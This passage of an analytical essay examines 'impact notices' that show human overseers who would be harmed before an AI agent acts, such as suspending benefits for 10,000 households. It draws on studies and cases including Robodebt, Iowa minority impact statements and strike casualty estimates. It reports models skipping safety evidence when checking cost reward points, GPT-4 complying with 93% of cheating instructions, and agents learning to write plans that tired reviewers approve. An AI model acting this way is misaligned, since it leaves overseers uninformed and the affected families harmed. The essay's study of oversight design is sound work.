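Participants here avoided an explanation of a score, which is different from an impact notice. But seeing that the AI had penalized women or non-White borrowers made participants more likely to override its recommendation. So the people with the most reason to avoid the information may be the ones whose decisions it would have changed. If an agency judges its officers on money saved, probably few of them will open an optional notice.

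People can also skip useful information by mistake. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants what they would pay to learn whether a gap in employment had caused a borrower's high-risk rating. Participants were then told that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time. This made the explanation more valuable, because they could ignore a rating based on the gap, but they offered 25.6% less for it. They offered more only after someone explained this reasoning to them. An officer who knows that people in border districts fly home through Ireland could similarly fail to ask whether the flags depend on flight records.

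The notice should show the main figures on the screen by default and keep only the supporting detail behind links. Vu's *Combatting Willful Ignorance* recommends avoiding strongly moral language because it threatens people's self-image and may make them less willing to look, though this still needs systematic testing. "About 5,000 of these households are probably eligible" seems safer than "Are you sure you want to take money from children?"

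### Agents can skip the check too

An alternative is to let the agent decide whether to look up who is affected. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models, all of which now have successors, a series of decisions about launching systems in areas such as healthcare and fraud detection. Before each decision, the model could inspect safety evidence or skip it. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

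The models inspected much less often when inspecting lost them points. In a smaller set of scenarios, all four always inspected when doing so carried no penalty and created no further duties. When inspecting lost them 60 points, against 100 points gained for a successful launch, the rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because inspection had been low in them before, so the rates shouldn't be generalized.

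Skipping can be sensible. A failed launch cost 150 points and a canceled one cost nothing. If every hidden problem causes a failure, inspection is worth its price when:

> cost of inspecting < 150 × chance of a problem

At a 10% chance, that means giving up as many as 15 points, and at 70%, as many as 105. A model that followed this rule would be very sensitive to the probability. In the main experiment, raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points, even though the models nearly always justified their choices by expected value.

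Tafveez found almost no sign that the models avoided evidence to escape a duty to fix problems. They avoided it because of its cost or because it put the reward for launching at risk. This problem differs from human wilful ignorance and is easier to solve. The agency can have ordinary code run the estimate before every large suspension, so the agent never has to decide whether the estimate is worth running.

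### Giving a machine a goal instead of an order

People can also avoid responsibility by keeping their instructions vague. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. They earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make a little more by lying. Some reported the results themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it.

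| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, gave very similar results. To cheat with explicit rules, participants had to write something like "if I roll a 2, report a 6". With the dial, they could ask for profit and let the machine misreport the roll.

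Suppose the head of the benefits agency tells an agent to recover as much money as possible. The agent may decide on the 10,000 suspensions by itself, even though nobody ordered it to cut off eligible families. An impact notice would state the specific action and whom it would harm, and somebody would have to approve it. The gap between 15% and 75% gives some reason to hope that this would make a difference. But nobody in these studies could review the machine's plan, and a quarter of people cheated even when they had to spell out what the machine should do.

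The danger seems smaller when people write instructions in ordinary language, as they do with current agents. About a quarter of people then said they had asked for some dishonesty, and they didn't ask for more of it from a machine than from a human agent. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents followed 42% of instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls, even though they earned a bonus for complying, while GPT-4 followed 93%. Newer models may well refuse more often.

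A clerk may refuse to carry out an order they find objectionable. An agency that replaces its clerks with an AI agent loses that check, and an impact notice doesn't restore it, because the notice goes to the person who gave the order.

### Uninformed or merely unwise

Environmental impact statements are the longest-running attempt to make institutions consider the effects of their actions beforehand. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to compare a project with its alternatives, but not to choose the least harmful option.

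In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court said that the National Environmental Policy Act forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could legally have decided, after a proper study, that the skiing was worth the loss of the area's entire mule deer herd. In 2025 the Court told judges to give agencies even more deference. The agency reviewing an 88-mile railway in Utah had already produced a statement of about 3,600 pages, and the Court ruled that it didn't have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage.

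Nobody knows what agencies would have built without environmental impact statements, so it is hard to show how much the statements change decisions. A 2004 review by Cashmore and colleagues, covering environmental assessments in several countries, concluded that the assessments played a limited role in decisions about approving and designing projects. The forecasts are rarely put to a clear test. Culhane and colleagues audited 239 forecasts from 29 American statements in the 1980s and found that many had held up mainly because they were vague.

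The law probably has some of its effect before a statement is published. An agency that will have to publish a project's expected damage has a reason to reduce it first, and many agencies scale down a project's effects until it no longer needs a full statement. The legal scholar Karkkainen argues that this is one of the law's main benefits. An impact notice could have a similar effect if officers started narrowing their lists before asking the agent to act, though they could also split one large list into several small ones.

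Environmental impact statements finished between 2013 and 2018 averaged more than 600 pages and typically took years to complete. Agencies put everything in partly because opponents can sue over anything missing. In 2023 Congress limited most statements to 150 pages. If a benefits agency's lawyers expect every notice to end up in court, its notices could also grow so long that officers stop reading them.

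### Iowa's minority impact statements

Iowa's statements on criminal-justice bills are shorter and name the groups affected, so they resemble an impact notice more closely. In 2007 a report by the Sentencing Project, a nonprofit, found that Iowa imprisoned Black people at 13.6 times the rate of white people, the widest gap of any state. The next year Iowa became the first state to require minority impact statements. Before either chamber debates a bill that changes crimes or sentences, legislative analysts must estimate how it will affect minorities, which under Iowa law include women and people with disabilities.

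The first results looked promising. In 2015 the Associated Press reviewed 61 racial-impact statements in Iowa (*1st racial-impact law seen as having modest effect in Iowa*). Six of the 26 bills that analysts expected to affect minorities disproportionately became law (23%), compared with 14 of the other 35 (40%). One popular proposal to punish people who resist jail guards died in committee after analysts warned that about 35% of offenders would probably be minorities.

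With so few bills, that gap could easily be due to chance, and it didn't last. University of Iowa researchers reviewed statements from 2009 to 2019 for the National Juvenile Justice Network's *The Promise of Racial Impact Statements* (2020). Between 22% and 36% of bills passed in every category of predicted impact. Even so, Axios ran the headline *How racial impact statements improved Iowa prison rates* (2024) above an article that cited the 2015 result.

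These passage rates may miss part of the effect. Analysts usually write a statement only after a bill leaves committee, so the data leave out proposals that legislators drop because they would get a bad rating. But a Republican committee chair told the Associated Press that the statements gave political cover to people who already opposed a bill for other reasons. If so, a low passage rate for badly rated bills would exaggerate the statements' effect.

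Legislators have gone ahead with bills knowing whom they would harm. Bleeding Heartland's *Policing bill would worsen Iowa's justice system disparities* reports that in 2021 analysts found that seven of the nine crimes in a policing bill had a conviction rate for Black Iowans above their share of the population. The Iowa House passed the bill, and it became law that June. Supporters may have thought the penalties were worth it. Like an impact notice, the analysts' statement gave legislators a number and left them to weigh it.

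Prison figures also don't settle whether the impact statements changed decisions. Simpson College (2018) found that the Black share of Iowa's prisoners stayed at 26% from 2009 to 2013. By 2016 the ratio of Black to white imprisonment rates had fallen from 13.6 to about 11, but the National Juvenile Justice Network doesn't attribute the fall to the statements. The statements apply only to new bills, so they could hardly have changed the ratio quickly.

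The statements also got worse. They typically had two or three paragraphs of analysis in 2009 but only two or three sentences by 2019. Analysts rated the effect of 52 bills as unknown over the period, 31 of them in the last two years, and often referred legislators to a general memo on the state's population. Legislators learn nothing about a bill's effect from an "unknown" rating, so the agency in the benefits case should track how often it marks effects as "unknown" in its notices and treat a rise as a fault to fix.

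Iowa also provides real-world evidence on defaults. *The Slow Race* (Nielson, 2023) reports that Iowa had produced more than 15 times as many statements as Connecticut, Oregon, New Jersey and Colorado combined. Iowa's statements are automatic, while Connecticut, Oregon and Colorado require a request. In Oregon, a member of each major party must make the request, and in Colorado, four legislative leaders can make five requests each per session. But a default does little without the data to complete the statements. New Jersey's statements are also automatic, yet it has produced few, which Nielson attributes to its lack of a system for collecting the data. Iowa has such a system in its central justice database.

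### Estimating deaths before a strike

The closest large-scale equivalent of an impact notice may be the US military's estimate of how many civilians a planned air strike could kill. Planners work out how far the weapon's effects will reach, look for civilian buildings inside that area, and estimate how many people are usually in them at that time of day. The person in charge gets the number before the strike, and if it is high, the decision goes to a more senior commander.

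Commanders sometimes approve a strike knowing that it may harm many civilians. Before US aircraft bombed an Islamic State cash store in Mosul in January 2016, commanders had been willing to consider up to 50 civilian casualties, according to CNN. They had an estimate of the possible toll and weighed it against the value of the target. An early assessment after the strike suggested that five to seven people had died.

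In other cases the planners were wrong about who was at the target. In July 2016 US special operations forces bombed what they took to be Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar, and reported killing 85 fighters. *The New York Times* later found that they had hit houses where families were sheltering, and that more than 120 villagers had died. The military acknowledged no more than 24 civilian deaths. In March 2017 a US aircraft dropped one bomb on a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers. Military investigators counted at least 105 dead civilians. They concluded that nobody in the coalition had known civilians were inside. They also concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State, which some residents disputed.

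Investigators look into the strikes that went wrong, so cases like these can't show how often the estimates fail. In a more systematic survey for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2017, Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and found that about one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition's own figures put the rate at about one in 157. This compares a count on the ground with the official count afterward, not with the estimates made before each strike, but planners who don't learn about most of the deaths can't correct their next estimate.

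The benefits agency could make the same mistake by counting only the wrongful suspensions that families successfully appeal. It would miss the families who gave up, and each new notice would predict too few errors.

A good estimate of civilian deaths also matters less when the number considered acceptable rises. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that, after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Israel's military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives, far more than it had usually allowed. The newspaper also reported that officers often relied on a crude model that used phone activity across a neighborhood to estimate how many people were in a building. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said its forces had followed the law. Under a higher limit, an officer could read the same estimate as before and approve a strike that previously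 needed a general's permission.

### What Australia's officials knew about Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone is unemployed and claims benefits from July to December, then earns A$26,000 from January to June. Averaging treats this as A$1,000 every two weeks for the whole year, so it looks as if the person hid A$13,000 while on benefits, even though they reported everything correctly.

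The government started the scheme in 2015 and expanded it the following year. A federal judge later said it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In November 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, received this advice at the time, the Law Society Journal reports. But Human Services still knew the main point. It mentioned in a February 2015 briefing to the social services minister that the law would need to change, yet the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterward said that no change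 was needed.

According to SBS, Human Services asked for legal advice three times in 2015 without directly asking whether averaging was lawful. To an outsider, this looks much like what the people who didn't click the button did, but an official could also have assumed that somebody else had checked.

*Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) places much of the blame on the heads of the in-house legal teams, who didn't pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior officials who didn't press for an independent opinion. In 2017 lawyers at Social Services wrote new advice that allowed averaging as a last resort. The new advice cited no legislation or cases and was inconsistent with the 2014 advice. Officials then used it to assure the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, that the scheme was lawful (Lawyers Weekly, *Compromised in-house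 lawyers condemned in robodebt report*).

An impact notice could have changed something only if somebody had read it, and no officer was approving each debt. Human Services had automated much of the work, and in 2016 it went from about 20,000 of these income reviews a year to about 20,000 a week. Some of the staff who did handle cases already understood the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors and then wrote to the head of the department in early 2017. She would have learned nothing new from a notice on her screen, and she had no authority to stop the scheme.

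A notice to the person in charge of the whole program, before the expansion in 2016, would have had a better chance. Software could have counted the debts that depended on averaging alone, and staff could have checked a few hundred of them against payslips and put the error rate in the notice. That would have been hard to dismiss as one employee's complaint, and it would have left a record for the Ombudsman. But the notice would have mentioned the 2014 legal advice only if somebody had entered it, and the people who had it weren't sharing it. A tool that used averaging to estimate its own error rate would also have missed the errors.

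By the end of 2016, ignorance was no longer a plausible excuse. The scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept it going for almost three more years (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). In 2017 the social policy professor Peter Whiteford warned publicly about income averaging, though he thought at the time that officials couldn't be doing it (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*). In 2019 the department received legal advice, in connection with a court case, that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. One official told the inquiry he had thought the advice applied only to that case (InDaily, *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt*, 2022).

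One more warning probably would not have persuaded people who had set aside all of these. In November 2019, while that case and another were before the Federal Court, the government finally adopted a rule that it would no longer raise a debt on averaged income alone.

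## What can a notice contribute to human oversight?

Information is only one of the things an overseer needs. Colleen Taylor, for example, understood what was wrong with Robodebt but couldn't stop it.

### What an overseer needs besides information

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) collects cases in which organizations wrongly assumed that putting a person in charge of an automated system would make it safe. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: overseers need a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to use their own judgment, and intentions that fit the role.

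For the benefits officer, these conditions and the EDPS's other advice come down to roughly this list:

- authority to refuse the whole batch, even if a senior manager wants it to go ahead
- time to look at some of the files
- enough experience of benefits work to recognize an eligible household
- evidence from outside the system under review, such as payroll records when the system flagged people by their travel
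- no penalty for stopping, even if the list later turns out to be sound

An impact notice can supply some of the evidence a person needs to oversee an AI tool, but the agency has to provide the time, guidance and authority to act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could override it, but they were overworked and had little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Better information about the people losing out would not have helped an adviser whose manager had banned overrides.

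Even a well-run office has limited time to check files. At three minutes per file, checking all 10,000 households in the benefits case would take 500 hours. An officer who approves the batch in an afternoon is relying almost entirely on the notice, so the source of its figures matters a great deal. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A clear but mistaken notice could likewise make an officer's decisions less accurate.

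The EDPS also warns against using oversight to justify a system that doesn't work. If notices keep predicting thousands of wrongful suspensions, the agency should fix its data matching rather than ask an officer to approve the mistakes every month.

### Do overseers correct a biased system?

Overseers often allow discrimination even when they know about it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 online experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of job or loan applicants. Some chose without AI, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a generic AI that used both and favored men and Germans.

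The researchers told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade. But participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. People who chose alone had favored women, while people using the generic AI discriminated against women.

This is discouraging for impact notices, but the warning had two weaknesses that a notice could avoid. It was general, like the privacy reminder that backfired in the photo-sharing experiments, and did not include the number of people harmed. Participants also had a financial reason to ignore it, because they earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and most of them would have done better by following either AI.

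In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A benefits agency could give its officers a rule, such as "refuse any batch in which more than a fifth of the households are probably eligible".

People sometimes follow a biased AI closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) had 528 people screen résumés of similar quality for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants followed the AI far less, perhaps because the applicants they judged differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave them other grounds for choosing. The trade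 publication HR Dive quotes Wilson as saying that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious".

Making the bias obvious may therefore help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions that people made alone, with AI, and with AI plus a visual display of its bias. Decisions were fairer with the display. This is the best evidence so far that showing group effects at the moment of decision can work, although a parole decision concerns one person, while the benefits officer has to judge thousands of cases at once.

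It also seems to help if overseers can do some of the work themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analyzed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters who searched by hand produced lists with a fairer gender balance than the AI did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked through the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates. Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so the jobs in each group may have differed in other ways. These recruiters could search a database of over 180,000 résumés without the AI, whereas an officer with only a notice and three buttons has no independent way to look for information.

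The notice in the benefits case has buttons to suspend benefits for 10,000 households, suspend them for 3,000 or refuse, and none of these should be marked "recommended". *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that helps people weigh possible answers. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but they needed less evidence before deciding when the AI gave a recommendation, and experts were as susceptible to this as novices.

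### Oversight that wears people down

An officer may start with the right skills and gradually lose them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent do less of the underlying work, so they get worse at judging it. As the agent improves, they also get less practice at catching its mistakes. Meanwhile, they have to follow a lot of fast-moving information while using the agent for their own tasks.

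Impact notices could worsen this problem. An officer who has read estimates for two years instead of handling cases may no longer know what an eligible family's file looks like, and so be unable to tell when an estimate is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which a developer trains an agent to produce plans that users approve. Tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so the agent learns to write more of them, which makes careful review even less likely. Training an agent on officers' responses to impact notices could similarly produce notices that are very likely to be approved, so the agency should forbid it.

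Their remedies fall into six groups. The examples apply them to the benefits agency:

| Remedy | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Officers write down their own guess at the error rate before they see the notice |
| Careful choice of what needs a decision | Code checks payroll records, and officers handle only what code can't settle |
| Monitoring the quality of review | Managers check whether officers spend longer on larger batches |
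| Training and practice | Officers decide some cases every month without AI |
| Limits on workload | Officers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Better-designed roles | Nobody approves a batch that counts toward their own savings target |

The argument rests partly on older research into automation in fields such as aviation, and partly on self-reports from people who use coding agents. Evidence that agents cause a lasting loss of skill is still limited. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, which requires following a plan as it unfolds.

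Better explanations and logs are necessary, but they seem unlikely to solve the problem on their own, because a tired officer may not use them properly. This favors remedies that work even when the officer isn't paying attention, such as breaks, rotation and separate roles. But these cost money, and an agency that bought an agent to save staff time may be reluctant to pay for them.

### Who gets the blame?

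A notice may make the officer easier to blame. If the screen displayed "expect 4,000 to 6,000 wrongful suspensions", the agency can say that the officer knew and approved them anyway. But the officer may have had ten minutes to decide, a savings target to meet and a manager who never accepts a refusal. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they can end up absorbing the blame for the technology and the organization behind it, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

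In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Investigators found that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

A good record can also show that people higher up were responsible, which is the best reply to this objection. When someone misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system let alerts pile up, instead of why the person didn't stop the failure. Investigators then need to know what the officer saw and for how long, who set the savings target, who decided how many mistakes were acceptable, and what happened to earlier refusals. If the officer refused two similar batches in May and a manager reversed both decisions, the manager bears much of the responsibility for the batch in June.

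Some of the responsibility may lie outside the agency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the software company controls the screen and the instructions, while the organization using the software controls workload and training. All of these can cause automation bias, but the AI Act mentions this bias only in the software company's duties. A log that shows both the screen and the officer's workload would help a court divide responsibility.

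The reply fails if the log contains only the notice and the officer's click, because an agency that planned to blame the officer would want that record. An agency should not be able to use the notice against its officers unless it can show that they are free to refuse. The agency should also send the running total of predicted mistakes to the head of the program, who can change the targets and the data matching.

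### From permission to contestation

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, offer a way to check whether a record is complete. They follow a single action through seven stages, from the permission that allowed it to the chance for an affected person to contest it. Applied to the benefits case, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Question | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorized the action, and within what limits? | The officer's instruction and the agency's rules for the agent |
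| Action | Which step had the consequence? | Changing 10,000 payments to "suspended" |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect? | The saved list, the data behind it and the notice |
| Checkpoint | Where can someone still stop it? | The officer's decision on the notice |
| Validation | What independent evidence supports it? | A check against payroll records |
| Recovery | How can the agency repair the damage? | Back payments, and compensation for late fees |
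| Contestation | How can an affected person get a review? | A contact and a deadline in the letter to each family |

The notice belongs mainly to the checkpoint stage. It adds to the trace, and its figures can help with validation if they come from independent records. It contributes almost nothing to recovery or contestation. A simple improvement would be to give the notice a reference number and print it in each family's letter. A family that appeals could then ask for the notice, and the reviewer would know which decision the appeal is about.

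Shi and DiFranzo used the stages to examine 63 public documents about AI agents. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. The tools agents can use were clearly described in 40 documents, logs or other monitoring in 37, and effects on third parties in 30. But only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, four an independent check, two a way to recover, and one a way for people to contest what the agent did. That last document was about designing contestable AI in general and didn't describe a working agent.

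Developers often recognize that agents affect other people but don't explain what those people can do about it. Many of the audited documents mentioned safeguards vaguely. Forty partly described a checkpoint, for example by promising human review without specifying when it happens. The audit covers only public documents, so it may miss controls that companies don't publish. One researcher did the main coding, and the documents were chosen for their detail, so the counts are weak evidence of how common these safeguards are across the industry.

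### Four arrangements for the benefits case

An agency can add other safeguards to fill these gaps. No published study appears to compare the four arrangements below, so the comparison relies on reasoning from the invented figures. As before, it assumes that half of the 10,000 households are eligible and would each wait four weeks for their money, a total of 20,000 household-weeks of waiting.

| Arrangement | Failures it catches | Failures it misses | Main cost |
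|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the operator alone | The officer doesn't know the likely harm | Inattention, pressure from managers, wrong figures | Minutes of one officer's time |
| Notice plus a second approver | One officer's lapse or conflict of interest | Errors in the notice, pressure on both officers | Twice the staff time, and more good batches blocked |
| Notice to affected people, with a delay | Facts missing from the agency's records | Families who don't get the letter or can't answer it | Another month of wrong payments, and staff to read replies |
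| Small first batch with automatic stops | Error rates much higher than predicted | Harm that appears late or affects a small group | Harm to the first families, and a delay for the rest |

A second approver helps most when the two officers decide separately. If each would miss a bad batch half the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it a quarter of the time. If the second officer always goes along with the first one's approval, the second review adds nothing. The EDPS notes that reviewing in parallel, without knowing the other person's decision, reduces the influence one reviewer has on the other. But both officers would still read the same notice, so an error in it could mislead both. Giving either officer a veto also blocks more good batches: if each wrongly refuses one in ten, and their mistakes are again unrelated, together they will block 19%.

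Writing to the families first brings in information that neither officer has, such as a mother's return by ferry. Suppose four-fifths of the eligible families prove their case within a month and the agency takes them off the list. Wrongful suspensions then fall from 5,000 to 1,000. The four-week delay prevents 16,000 household-weeks without money for eligible families, but it also adds 20,000 household-weeks of wrong payments to 5,000 ineligible households. Leaving aside staff costs, the delay is worthwhile if a week without money for an eligible family counts for more than 1.25 weeks of wrong payment. Most people would probably set the weight higher.

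This arrangement depends on people being able to answer the letter. If people gave up halfway through HMRC's 14-page version, many more than a fifth of eligible families would stay on the list. Families who are ill, have moved or don't read the language well are the most likely to miss the deadline, and may also need the money most.

The agent might start with a small batch, suspending payments to 100 randomly chosen households and waiting four weeks. If more than ten prove that they are eligible, the software blocks the other 9,900 suspensions. About 50 households would lose their payments by mistake, compared with 5,000 if all 10,000 suspensions went ahead. If 60% of those 50 prove their eligibility in time, the software is almost certain to block the rest. But if only 20% do, the expected number is ten, and the software would block the rest only about 42% of the time. Staff should therefore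 check all 100 files instead of counting appeals. During the four-week wait, ineligible households in the rest of the list would also receive about 19,800 household-weeks of payments, nearly the same as if staff wrote to everyone first.

HMRC's pilot was something like a first batch, but no rule required the agency to stop when the results were poor, and the full rollout followed a different process. A first batch is useful only if later batches follow the same process and nobody can quietly ignore the result.

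For benefit suspensions, writing to the families first looks best because it can prevent most of the harm and doesn't depend on the officer's attention. A notice to the officer is easy enough to add, and could help the officer see why the delay is needed. Starting with a first batch makes more sense when the affected people are hard to reach or the action's effects show up quickly.

### How a regulator could test it

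Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, regulators will have to judge whether an agency's oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to do this. A regulator can use a checklist of items such as a stop button and staff training, which is quick, but an agency could pass even if its officers approve everything. A regulator can also run a trial to see whether overseers detect errors and override them correctly. A trial gives much better evidence, but it takes specialists and money, and the results may not hold after a software update or in another office. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a trial when the checklist leaves doubt.

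For a trial at the benefits agency, the regulator could plant old batches in the officers' normal work, as the agency might do itself. Airport security already does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them.

The regulator would need to count the good batches that officers refuse as well as the bad ones they approve, because an officer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It would also need a fair number of batches. If officers stop 24 of 30 bad ones, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%.

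Besides comparing the notice with a bare prompt, the regulator could put a wrong estimate in the notice, while leaving the correct evidence in the files, to see whether officers check it. It could also run the trial at the end of a busy week to see whether they have enough time.

A trial can't fully test whether officers are free to refuse, because no manager is waiting for a planted batch. To test that, the regulator should look at real refusals, including how many were reversed by managers and what happened to the officers afterward. A high approval rate alone proves little. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which could mean the system was good or officers had stopped thinking for themselves.

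Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision rarely proves automation bias. They suggest that experts review the records, including time stamps. If a user approved forty long notices after 15 seconds each, it would be hard to argue that the user had reviewed them carefully.

Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an AI that selects three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% required by a common rule of thumb, but people can reasonably disagree about whether the selection was unfair. The regulator should therefore score officers only on clear cases, using the weight the agency chose beforehand for wrongful suspensions.

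Planted batches and time stamps are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues warn. If managers use the results to rank officers, officers will learn to look careful, perhaps by leaving each notice open for five minutes. The agency would learn more if it treated a missed batch as a reason to offer a break or more training, and gave the regulator office-wide results without naming individuals.
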